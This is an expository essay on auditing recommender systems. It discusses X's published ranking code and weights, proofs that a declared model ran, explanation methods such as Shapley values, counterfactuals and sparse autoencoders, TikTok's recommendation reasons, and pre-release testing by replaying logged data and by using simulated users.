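Twitter published its recommender code on 31 March 2023. X describes a typical recommender pipeline in the repository. About half the posts came from a search index of posts by accounts the user follows, and other sources supplied posts from strangers. A "light ranker" made a first selection, a neural network called the "heavy ranker" scored the posts that remained, and filters removed posts for legal, safety and commercial reasons. The repository has build files for most components but none for the whole system, so an outsider can't simply compile and run it.

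Messing called Twitter's code release "highly redacted" in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, though he saw no sign that the published parts were fake. Fortune (2023) noted that much of the system depended on machine-learning models that the release did not define.

In his second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explains that nobody outside Twitter could work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. Twitter had released code for training its models but not the models or the data, which would have exposed users' private behaviour. For most kinds of rule-breaking content, Twitter also withheld the classifiers' training code, because it feared that people would use it to evade them. Narayanan considers this a serious gap, since platforms increasingly demote borderline posts quietly instead of removing them.

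He thought the ranking formula was the most important disclosure, but it wasn't in the code. Twitter changed the ranking weights too often to store them there, so it had to publish them separately. The code holds only placeholders for them. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the weight for a reply that the post's author then answers can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000 without new code, so the same software can strongly promote or demote such conversations.

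Press accounts disagree about the actual weights Twitter's algorithm gave to likes, replies and retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* traces its figures to a file in Twitter's machine-learning repository, which lists 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author answers. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the updated file by parameter name, with 1 for a retweet. A predicted reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes or 13.5 retweets, but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) equates it with 27 retweets. Social Media Today wrongly presents the weights as marks out of 100. A reader quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* gives nearly the reverse order, with 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply.

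That last list may be wrong about which ranking stage the numbers belong to, more than about the numbers themselves. *Twitter Algorithm Review* points out that the light and heavy rankers valued likes and replies differently. A weight is of little use in an audit report unless the auditor also gives its stage and date.

Even a correct number is easy to misread. Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four, but Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean they got two to four times the reach. Reach also depends on what else is competing for each place in the feed and on how users respond, and only Twitter could have measured it.

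The 2023 code also contained labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican". The software might use such a label to change a score or only to gather statistics, so the labels alone don't prove favouritism, although many readers thought they did. An auditor has to trace every place where the program reads a label and check whether any of them affects the ranking.

### The releases of 2026

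In January 2026 X published a new system, in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts 15 actions for each post. The code runs to just under 10,000 lines (Paul, *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*). X published the formula but left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget. PPC Land (2026) found no trained model, no training data and nothing about how X ranks adverts, although Elon Musk, the company's owner, had promised to release the advertising code too. In its documentation, X calls the published model "representative" of the internal one, apart from some changes for scale. In some ways this was a step back from 2023. An auditor could list the actions that counted and the order of the filters, but couldn't tell whether a reply counted more than a like.

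In May X also published the software that blends in adverts, some of its content classifiers and a small trained model that anyone can run from retrieval to ranking. The model has two layers and comes in an archive of about three gigabytes. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* notes that the weights were still missing.

X designed its ranker so that a post's score doesn't depend on the other posts being scored at the same time. An auditor can test this on a small model by scoring a post alone, then again among 50 others, and comparing the results. A mistake in the code that the small and full models share would probably show up in the small model too. The small model's preference for some posts over others is weak evidence about the full model's, because these preferences come from the parameters, which differ between the two models.

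X released far more on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the release included working ranking weights, the visibility filters, systems that score spam and abuse, and the code that trains and runs the ranker in production. X also supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for experiments, but a model trained on synthetic data won't have the parameters that rank real feeds.

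| Release | Ranking weights | Model | What an auditor can verify | What an auditor cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | In a separate file | Training code for the ranker | That paying subscribers' scores get a multiplier | Why one tweet outranked another |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Design only | Which actions count, and the order of the filters | Whether a reply counts more than a like |
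| May 2026 | Withheld | Small trained sample | That the published pipeline runs, and that posts don't affect each other's scores | What the full model favours |
| August 2026 | Published | Production training code and synthetic data | How much each prediction counts, and which labels limit a post | Whether the predictions and labels are accurate |

### What the August code reveals

An auditor can compare the weights from both years to see what X changed. A like still counts 0.5 and a repost 1. The weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5, and copying a post's link now counts 20. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for ignoring how long people linger on a post, since counting that time rewards posts they can't help staring at. According to JOPR, the August formula adds 0.004 for each second a person is predicted to spend on a post, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.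 An auditor with a criterion against viewing time, like the one the European Commission wants for TikTok, could fail X's formula just by reading the settings file.

The weight for a report is −234, which is 468 times the size of the weight for a like, but the weights multiply predictions about this viewer, not counts of past likes and reports. Soon after the release, people were claiming that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added this explanation to the code the next day. Antipov adds that reports are on average over a thousand times less likely than likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the score and the predicted report subtracts 0.0117, less than half as much.

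Two accounts of how X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author show why an auditor should read the code itself. Antipov describes a multiplier that decays by 0.5 with each further post and never drops below 0.25, which suggests that an author's first three posts get 100%, 50% and 25% of their original scores. JOPR gives 100%, 62.5% and 43.75%. On JOPR's figures, the code halves only the part of the multiplier above the floor, so the second post gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A programmer could write either version from a specification that gave only a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25.

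The code also contains written rules of the kind that matters most in an ethical audit. JOPR found a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, with the relevant law quoted in a comment above it. A lawyer and a programmer could compare the two line by line and check, for instance, whether the law lets X treat posts differently when they come from accounts the viewer follows. But they couldn't tell from the code whether X correctly identifies the posts that the law covers.

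Other rules have no visible guideline behind them. Antipov found a label reserved for emergencies, which puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. The code determines what happens once a post has the label. Who may declare an emergency, and on what grounds, is a matter of company policy, so an auditor would have to ask for the policy and a record of each use.

### How much publication is worth

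X argues that publishing its ranking code lets people judge whether the company limits their reach and treats them fairly. In January Musk conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" but said that people could at least watch the company improve it, which no other social media company allowed. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, said in August that the company wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code. X is also testing a tool that lets some users download the labels that may have limited their posts. According to Social Media Today, Coleman suggests that users give a language model the code and their account data and ask it what affects their visibility. That could work for a filter or a label, but it can't recover the predictions, because they come from parameters that users don't have.

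Academic critics were harsher, though they were discussing the thin January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such releases give a "pretense" of transparency, because people think they can use them to audit the system but can't. He added that more and more decisions happen inside neural networks that even X's engineers don't understand. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test alternative recommenders, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

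Lazzaroni also said that the old system ranked posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares, whereas the new one predicts what each user will do. This is wrong about the main ranker of 2023, which already multiplied its weights by predicted probabilities. In 2026, X mostly changed how it makes the predictions.

Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) argues in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier code openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, while in the new system such preferences are in the trained model. If angry posts attract more replies, the model learns to recommend anger without a programmer writing a political rule. Code without political rules is therefore not good evidence that the feed is either neutral or slanted, because the code can't show what the model learned. Measuring the political effects of X's feed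 requires experiments on users.

The August release addresses only some of these complaints. It includes the weights, which were the most obvious omission in January. It also weakens the idea that everything has moved into the model. In May X boasted that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, yet the August settings include numbers that people chose and outsiders can now dispute: a 25% discount for posts from strangers, a boost for little-known authors, and a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for posts by people who follow each other.

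Thickstun's main objection still holds for any question about what the feed favours. This is because, as Narayanan points out, two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) is about the parts that X deliberately left out of the release. X has a real reason to withhold them, since spammers can also read the code, but auditors would most want to inspect the secret filters.

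### Whether the published code is the code that runs

The analysis so far assumes that X runs the code it published. In July Musk promised to open the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that his earlier offers of transparency fell short. Pensler reports that unnamed academics saw the ranking code before the August release, but reading the code does not show whether it matches what runs on X's servers.

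An auditor with access to the servers can make that comparison by compiling the reviewed code themselves and checking that the result is identical to the installed program. They can also replay old requests. In the toy feed, if a log records P(like) = 0.10, P(share) = 0.02 and a final score of 0.12 for the cooking video, the weight must have been (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.02 = 1, even if the settings file now contains a different value. Replays should cover every experimental group, because some of X's settings vary between groups.

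Both methods require the company to give someone access to its systems. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), looked for a way to assure the public without that access. They wanted computer systems to have procedural regularity, meaning that a system decides every case by the same rules and its operators fix those rules before seeing the cases. A company could not then secretly apply a special rule to a critic or a rival.

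The approach relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string of characters that the company computes from its code, ranking weights and model parameters and then publishes. The string doesn't reveal their contents, and the company can't change them later without detection. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a recommender, the statement would be that the committed model produced a given ranking from a particular user's data and set of candidate items.

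Suppose the toy company commits to w = 1 and keeps the number secret. A user receives the cooking video first, with a proof. The user's software checks the proof against the published string, which confirms that the committed formula produced this order without revealing w. If the company secretly used w = 4 for this user, the dieting video would come first and the company couldn't produce a valid proof. Since all users check against the same string, they know that the same formula ranked all their feeds. A company that runs experiments would also have to commit to how it assigns people to groups.

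Such proofs take far more computation than the ranking itself, so a platform would probably prove only a sample, which can still work well. If a company used a different model for 1% of its rankings and an auditor demanded proofs for 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The company would have to record its rankings before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

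The proof establishes only that the declared system ran. A company could commit to w = 4, put extreme dieting at the top of a teenager's feed and prove that it had followed its own formula. The rule with the 90% label and the 80% age detection would also pass, because the filter correctly applies the rule to the estimates it receives, and all 2,800 forbidden showings would come with valid proofs. The proof doesn't cover inputs unless the company commits to those too. If someone removed the cooking video before ranking began, the remaining videos would still be in the correct order.

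TikTok's US business relies on a trusted reviewer instead of public code or proofs. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the business, with the software company Oracle as its security partner. Under the announced terms, the venture continually reviews and validates source code with Oracle's help, and retrains the recommender on American users' data inside Oracle's cloud. Unlike outsiders reading X's repository, a reviewer in this position can control where the code runs as well as inspect it. But Oracle owns 15% of the venture, so it isn't independent of the company whose software it reviews. The arrangement was also a response to American fears about Chinese access to data and influence over the feed, and reviewers looking for those problems could approve a recommender that sends dieting videos to teenagers. If Narayanan is right that data shapes a recommender more than code does, retraining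 could also make the American feed behave differently from the original with almost no change to the code for reviewers to find.

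## Why readable code can leave behaviour unexplained

Suppose the toy company publishes its code, ranking weights and all its model parameters, and proves that these are the ones in use. An auditor can then recompute P(share) = 0.05 for the dieting video but still not know why the model predicts 0.05 rather than 0.02.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people lack the expertise to read code. And machine learning produces computations, often very large ones, that don't match the way people reason.

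Publishing code addresses only the secrecy, and only for the parts the company publishes. Readers still need expertise to understand it. The people who thought that one report on X cancels 468 likes had the correct weight but misunderstood what it multiplied. An auditor can hire experts, but they can't overcome the mismatch either, and they can explain less of the ranking now that X has moved to a learned ranking model.

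Mittelstadt illustrates the mismatch with a neural network trained to recognise dog breeds from labelled photographs and expert knowledge about traits such as skull shape. The network may name breeds correctly, but it may not rely on the traits a person would use. Many recommenders don't even receive a description of the items. The model in the toy feed might contain nothing that corresponds to dieting, only a pattern that people who watched certain videos tended to share certain others. Mittelstadt points out that a newspaper editor, by contrast, can normally explain why she ran a story.

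### What an auditor might want to understand

Understanding a model can mean predicting what it will show, explaining why it showed a particular video to a particular person, or knowing what would happen if someone changed it. How much of this an auditor needs depends on the audit criterion.

| Audit criterion | What the auditor needs to do |
|---|---|
| At most two extreme-dieting videos in any 50 recommendations to a user under 18 | Predict or record outputs |
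| Any reason the company gives a user for a recommendation is true | Explain one output |
| The system does not infer any user's state of health | Explain outputs across many users |
| A new cap on repeated themes does not hide videos about recovery | Know what a change would do |

Predicting a model's rankings takes the least understanding. Anyone with a working copy of the model can enter a viewing history and see the ranking, and a regulator could enforce the limit of two in 50 without learning why the model ranks as it does.

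The criterion about health is the hardest. A feed that infers that a girl has an eating disorder may recommend the same videos as one that only shows her what similar viewers watched. The company and the auditor would first have to agree on what counts as inferring, since no part of a trained model is labelled "health". Studying the model cannot show whether it meets a criterion about effects on people.

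### Removing past views

The simplest way to explain a recommendation is to delete views from the user's history one at a time. The auditor records a video's score, deletes one past view, runs the model again, and restores the view before moving on to the next. The views whose deletion lowers the score most seem to be the ones that led to the recommendation.

This method can fail completely. Suppose a recommender scores a dieting video 0.8 if a viewer has watched a fasting diary, a video on counting calories, or both, and 0.2 if she has watched neither. For a viewer who has watched both, the score stays at 0.8 if the auditor deletes only the fasting diary or only the calorie video from her history. Each video appears irrelevant, yet deleting both lowers the score by 0.6. Li, Luo and colleagues had the same problem when they switched off the components of a film recommender one at a time.

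A common remedy is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. The auditor starts with an empty history, adds the views in every possible order, and averages what each contributes, rather than deleting views from the full history. Whichever of the two views comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.3. That is better than zero, but a quite different model would produce the same result.

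| Past views in the history | Score if either view is enough | Score if each view adds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the fasting diary | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Only the calorie video | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both models give each view a Shapley value of 0.3. If the viewer deletes the fasting diary from her history, her score falls to 0.5 under one model and stays the same under the other. Shapley values divide the credit for one output fairly, but an auditor can't tell from them how changing the input would affect that output.

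Researchers can test a list of the views that supposedly mattered most to a recommendation by deleting views in that order. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 explanation methods on six recommenders and three public datasets, using 500 users for each test. The researchers deleted a tenth of a user's history at a time and recorded how often the recommended item stayed in the top three. A method called LXR did well with a simple recommender trained on the film ratings in MovieLens-1M. The recommended film stayed in the top three for 13% of the steps when the supposedly important films were deleted first, and for 50% when the unimportant ones were. On Amazon fashion data, where users had only five or six past items, a method called ACCENT did no better than its own list in reverse (14.9% against 14.5%).

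### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have led to a different recommendation. In an example from *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025), a user gets *John Wick* because she liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and would otherwise have got *Mean Girls*. A method called ACCENT finds such explanations by taking the top-ranked film and a lower-ranked one, then searching for the smallest set of films in the user's history whose removal would reverse their order. It estimates the new scores with influence functions, a statistical technique that avoids retraining the model for each set.

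This approach can handle the viewer with the two dieting videos, because the smallest set that lowers her score contains both. People may still misread the result. If the smallest set behind a *John Wick* recommendation is *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, removing only one of them won't change the recommendation, so a user who wants fewer violent films and deletes only *Taken* will still get *John Wick*.

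Finding the smallest set is also hard. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of MovieLens-1M, users had rated about 95 films on average. A history of that length contains 4,465 pairs, which a computer can check quickly, but about ten trillion sets of ten. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, and find either short explanations that often fail or long ones that usually work. In the test with the simple film recommender, ACCENT removed about one past film on average and pushed the recommended film out of the top three in 18% of cases. LXR succeeded in 81% but removed about 11 films. It deletes every film with an importance score above 0.5, so some of the 11 may not have affected the result.

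*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) used another recommender on the same ratings and tried to push the top film out of the top five by removing films from the user's history. This took between 10 and 21 removals on average, depending on the method, and at most 7% of the successful cases needed fewer than three. A list of 20 films explains little to a user, so the researchers gave language models samples of the removed films and of the rest of the user's history, which the models condensed into phrases such as "adventure romances from 1995".

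Most of the phrases read well, but even those from the best combination of methods matched only about half of the films they were supposed to describe. One user's phrase, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", got full marks for language but fitted 25% of the films that had influenced the recommendation and 45% of the others in the user's history. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) warns about explanations like this, which sound plausible but don't show why the recommender chose an item.

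### Simpler stand-in models

An auditor can also train a simpler model to imitate the recommender, and study that instead. This model might be a short list of rules, a decision tree or a weighted sum. To build one for a single user, the auditor makes many altered copies of that user's history, gets the recommender's score for each, and looks for the simple model that best reproduces those scores. A model that imitates the whole system needs examples from many users.

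*Why didn't more people see it?* (2026) applies this to a question that musicians and other suppliers ask. The researchers trained stand-ins to predict how much exposure three recommenders in two domains would give each item, using facts such as its popularity and its similarity to other items. The stand-ins reproduced between 83% and 93% of the variation in exposure, and how a song sounded made hardly any difference. Rewriting the chorus therefore probably won't help a musician get more exposure. Because the stand-ins describe total exposure, they can't explain why one particular listener never heard her song.

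A stand-in's fidelity, the percentage of cases in which it agrees with the original, can be high even when it makes serious errors. For example, the rule "0.8 if the viewer watched the fasting diary, otherwise 0.2" gives the wrong score only for people who watched the calorie video but not the diary. If they make up 1% of users, the rule is right for 99%, but an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that someone who counts calories but has never seen the diary is safe from the dieting video.

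Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numerical quantities and found that some stand-ins agreed closely with a network but lost whatever had made it more accurate than simple models. In several cases, the stand-ins predicted worse than a simple formula trained directly on the data. Someone who studies such a stand-in may learn a lot about what the network has in common with simple models without learning why it was more accurate.

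Auditors can't always avoid this problem by requiring perfect agreement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes work by Vidal and Schiffer on models that combine many decision trees. In principle, a single tree can reproduce such a model exactly, but even checking whether a given tree does so is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

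### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

While a model ranks videos, it internally represents the user's history as a list of numbers, each of which usually mixes many things. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which most entries are zero. Researchers hope that each of the remaining entries, called features, will correspond to something people can name.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, tried this on a small film recommender whose internal list, x, had 64 numbers. Their autoencoder converted x into 2,048 features, h, and then tried to rebuild x from them. They trained it to minimise

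‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second adds up the sizes of the features, so it penalises using many of them at once, and λ sets how heavily. With λ = 0.1, about 102 features were active at a time. When the researchers put the rebuilt numbers back into the recommender, its accuracy hardly suffered. It fell from 0.100 to 0.098 on nDCG, a measure that rewards ranking the film a user really watched next near the top.

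To name the features, the researchers looked for the one that best tracked each film genre. The average correlation between these features and their genres was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original 64 numbers. The correlation was 0.71 for horror but only 0.29 for crime. Other features matched groups that no genre label covered, such as the *Star Wars* films and Japanese anime.

They then changed features and ran the recommender again. Setting the science-fiction feature to −2 removed every science-fiction film from one user's recommendations, and setting it to +5 left another user with only science-fiction films. Changes smaller than 2 in either direction usually reduced the recommender's accuracy by less than 10%. Of the methods here, this comes closest to letting an auditor see what a change would do.

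An auditor who already knows what to look for may not need an autoencoder. The same researchers used labelled films to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise genres from the 64 numbers. Its average correlation was 0.7, and it changed the recommendations about as effectively as the autoencoder did. For the criterion about health, an auditor could train a probe with volunteers who disclose whether they have an eating disorder. If the probe can then identify which new volunteers have one from the model's internal numbers, those numbers contain that information. The auditor would still have to alter them and check whether the ranking changes, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

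Autoencoders are better suited to finding what nobody thought to look for, but they also miss things. In a music dataset, one of the recommender's original numbers tracked pop music much more closely than any autoencoder feature did. So an auditor who finds no health feature can't conclude that the model infers nothing about health.

*Opening the Black Box* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025) gives reason for caution. It compared how features responded to invented users who had watched only popular films and others who had watched only obscure ones. Adjusting the features that responded differently raised the share of obscure films in the recommendations from 49% to 62%, while accuracy (nDCG) fell from 0.117 to 0.111. But adding random noise to the features raised the share to 55% with about the same loss of accuracy, so a good part of the gain didn't depend on knowing what the features meant. The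 62% also came from adjusting all 4,096 features, so it is poor evidence that the preference for popular films is confined to a few features an auditor could inspect. The method looked better on music data, where it raised the share from 87% to about 92% and noise lowered it slightly.

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) extracted 50 features from a recommender trained on Amazon fashion data and had a language model label them. Six features responded to women's clothing. For 50 users, strengthening these six features by 50% raised women's items from 53% to 54% of recommendations, and weakening them by 50% lowered the share to 52%. The effects were in the expected direction, and the researchers argue that the opacity of such models is not fundamental. But the six features evidently have little control over how many women's items people see, which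 an auditor who had read only the labels might not have expected.

### TikTok's reasons for its recommendations

Some platforms explain their recommendations to users. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. They used automated sock-puppet accounts, so they knew what each account had done. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. Every explanation included generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country.

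*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure but attributes it to "accounts", whereas the original abstract describes a single account. The figure may also be out of date, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon stopped holding.

A single account is still enough to prove that TikTok gave a false reason, even without access to the model, but the researchers couldn't learn from it why the videos really appeared. If an account has commented on cooking videos, the same message would match its history even if comments played no part in the ranking, so a match doesn't prove that the reason is true. To test whether comments affect the ranking, an auditor could run two accounts that behave identically except that one comments, and see whether their feeds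 differ more than those of two accounts that behave exactly alike.

Solarova and colleagues point out that false explanations could also make an audit unreliable. An auditor who uses a platform's explanations to judge whether its recommender complies with the law is relying on evidence from the system being audited.

### Whether an audit needs understanding

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of models that are interpretable by design, meaning that people can follow the whole calculation. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that was always right would amount to the model itself. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) accepts interpretable models as the ideal, but argues that a well-tested explanation is useful where only an opaque model is accurate enough, because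 anyone can measure how closely the explanation matches the model. This argument is weaker for ethical audits than for forecasting, because a measure of the average match doesn't show whether the errors fall on a small group of vulnerable users.

Alfasi and colleagues report that interpretable recommenders often predict less well, which is the usual objection to them. But a less accurate feed mainly means less entertainment for users and less revenue for the company, which is a smaller sacrifice than a less accurate medical diagnosis. A company could also limit the loss with a hybrid model, which sends some cases to an interpretable part and the rest to an opaque one. The survey on combinatorial optimization describes models of this type. The toy company could rank health videos for under-18s with a short published formula and leave everything else to the trained model.

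A stronger objection is that a readable rule can still behave badly. Anyone can follow the formula P(like) + w × P(share), yet it ranked extreme dieting first. Even if the predictions also came from a simple rule, such as counting how many similar viewers shared a video, the result would depend on what those viewers did, so an auditor would still have to test it.

This is the best argument that tested behaviour is enough. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users, record how the algorithm responds and analyse the results, which they can do without understanding the model. Supporters can add that interpretability researchers rely on such tests too. Klenitskiy and colleagues confirmed what their science-fiction feature did by changing it and counting the science-fiction films recommended.

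One argument for examining a model's internals is that nobody can test everything. The 3,381 films in the MovieLens data used by Nguyen and colleagues form 5.7 million pairs, and a recommender might respond to any pair in a way that tests of each film alone would not reveal. Knowing the model's internals helps auditors choose which combinations to test, and may give them some idea of how it will behave in cases they haven't tested.

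Mittelstadt worries less about which method auditors use than about companies that give up on all of them. He accepts that the logic of some decisions may be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans, but writes that believing this "should not be an excuse to surrender high quality political discourse." Even a company that can't explain each recommendation should count the dieting videos that teenagers see, and change the feed when there are too many. Companies can fairly object to a law that demands a reason for every recommendation, because they can't honestly explain what their own engineers don't understand, and the law would produce more reasons like TikTok's.

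Auditors have good reason to rely on tests for checking limits on outputs, provided that they repeat the tests when the model changes. Tests are much less adequate when a company promises that its model won't do something internally, such as infer users' health. The company chose the model, so it should have to show that somebody can check the promise. If it can't, it should use a simpler model for that task or stop making the promise.

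## Testing behaviour before release

Auditors can test whether outputs stay within limits without understanding how the model works, and they can start before any user receives the new version. The table lists the main tests from least to most realistic. The ethical review should already have set the limits in the last column.

| Test | What goes in | What auditors measure | What would stop the release |
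|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Logged recommendations, users' reactions, and the old recommender's probability of choosing each item | The estimated rate of harm reports with the new version | An estimate above the limit, or too many items with no history in the log |
| Simulation | The new recommender and invented users with profiles and viewing histories | The sequence of items each user receives, and the user's responses | A plausible teenager who gets more than two extreme-dieting videos in 50 |
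| Limited live trial | A small random group of real users, and a similar group with the current feed | Recommendations, harm reports and hidden videos | A harm rate above the limit at any check during the trial |

### Replaying logged data

In the simplest replay, an auditor runs the new recommender on logged requests and counts the dieting videos in its rankings. The count doesn't show how people would have reacted to videos they were never shown.

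To estimate those reactions, auditors can use inverse propensity scoring. This method treats each version of the recommender as a policy, a rule that gives every item some probability of appearing. A logged reaction counts for more if the new policy would choose that item more often than the old policy did, and for less if it would choose it less often:

estimated harm rate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × (new probability of the item shown / old probability of the item shown)

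Here n is the number of logged showings, and rᵢ is 1 if the user reported harm after showing i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the toy feed chooses between a cooking video, A, and an extreme-dieting video, B, with the same probabilities for every user. Under the old policy, w = 1, it chooses B 10% of the time. With w = 4, it would choose B 50% of the time. The log contains 1,000 showings under the old policy, 900 of A and 100 of B.

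| Video | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Logged reports | Reports × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The old policy produced 29 reports in 1,000 showings, or 2.9%. The new one would produce an estimated 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%. This matches the rate expected from an equal mix of A and B, since 1% of viewers reported A and 20% reported B.

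Nearly all of that estimate comes from 20 people, each counted five times, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 15%. If the old policy had chosen B only 1% of the time, each report about B would count 50 times, and a single extra report would raise the estimate by five percentage points. Analysts often cap the ratios to keep estimates steady. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) describes the general problem as a trade-off between bias and variance. The bias is dangerous in a safety test because capping discounts harm from the video that the new policy favours. A cap of 3 would lower the estimate here to 6.5%.

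The method fails for items the old policy never showed. Suppose the new policy would choose A 50% of the time, B 10%, and a new video, C, 40%. The log contains no reactions to C, so the formula counts only A and B and gives 2.5%, an apparent improvement on 2.9%. If 30% of viewers would report C, the true rate is 14.5%. An auditor can detect the gap by averaging the ratios over all 1,000 showings. The average should be close to 1, as in the first example, but here it is 0.6 because 40% of the new policy's choices are missing from the log.

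Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that methods based on these ratios can "fail catastrophically" in such cases, which are common when there are many items. Their remedies include barring the new policy from recommending items without a history and using a model to predict the missing reactions. A company could also show every item to some users at random, but *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) points out that users are unlikely to put up with irrelevant items. The risk of harm is a stronger objection when, for example, a 15-year-old could be shown a dieting video.

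Replay also misses feedback over time. The formula treats each showing as a separate event, yet a fifth dieting video may affect someone differently from the first. Auditors can apply the formula to whole sequences, but the ratios multiply. Three showings of B in a row have a ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the old policy would produce such a run only once in every thousand sets of three. Even a huge log doesn't record what happens after release, when the model retrains on the extra views of B and video creators notice what has become popular.

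### Simulated users

In a simulation, auditors can show any item and let a session run for as long as they like. Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, written for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that some services already do this with bots on a copy of their platform. Newer simulators give a language model a description of a person and a page of recommendations, and the model predicts what that person would do.

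For some criteria, the simulated user need not be realistic. To check whether the toy feed breaks up runs of similar videos, an auditor can write a script that watches every dieting video to the end. If the feed then shows nine dieting videos in 50, it fails even though the user is artificial, because the real recommender produced the list. Auditors can use sock-puppet accounts in the same way after release. Realism matters when the auditor wants to know how people would react, such as whether they would report a video or close the app.

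Users simulated by language models tend to accept recommendations too readily. Simulated users accept most films that a conversational system suggests, whatever their stated tastes, while real users reject nearly half, according to earlier research cited in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026).

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found a related fault that could badly mislead an audit. They gave simulated film viewers lists of 20 films and varied the proportion of good matches. In a simulator called Agent4Rec, viewers described as inactive gave an average satisfaction score of 3.18 when half the films were good matches. When the same viewers were described as highly active, the average was 6.51, even though only one film in ten was a good match. Among real users in the same film data, the more active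 ones gave lower ratings. Audits are often most concerned about heavy users, and one that relied on this simulator would find them satisfied even when most of the films were poor matches. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by making the simulator compare each page with the user's past tastes before deciding whether to continue.

Many of these simulators run on older models such as GPT-4o-mini, but a newer model won't necessarily solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks that involved AI agents rather than recommenders. The simulated users gave more uniformly positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

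Training simulators on real behaviour seems to help more. *Mirroring Users* (2025) found this using feedback from recommender users. In *AlignUSER* (2026), human shoppers viewed 5.3 pages per session, and simulated shoppers with the new training viewed 5.1, compared with between 3.5 and 4.6 for earlier simulators. The new simulator's purchase rate differed from the human rate by 2.1 percentage points, while the best earlier simulator's differed by 9.9.

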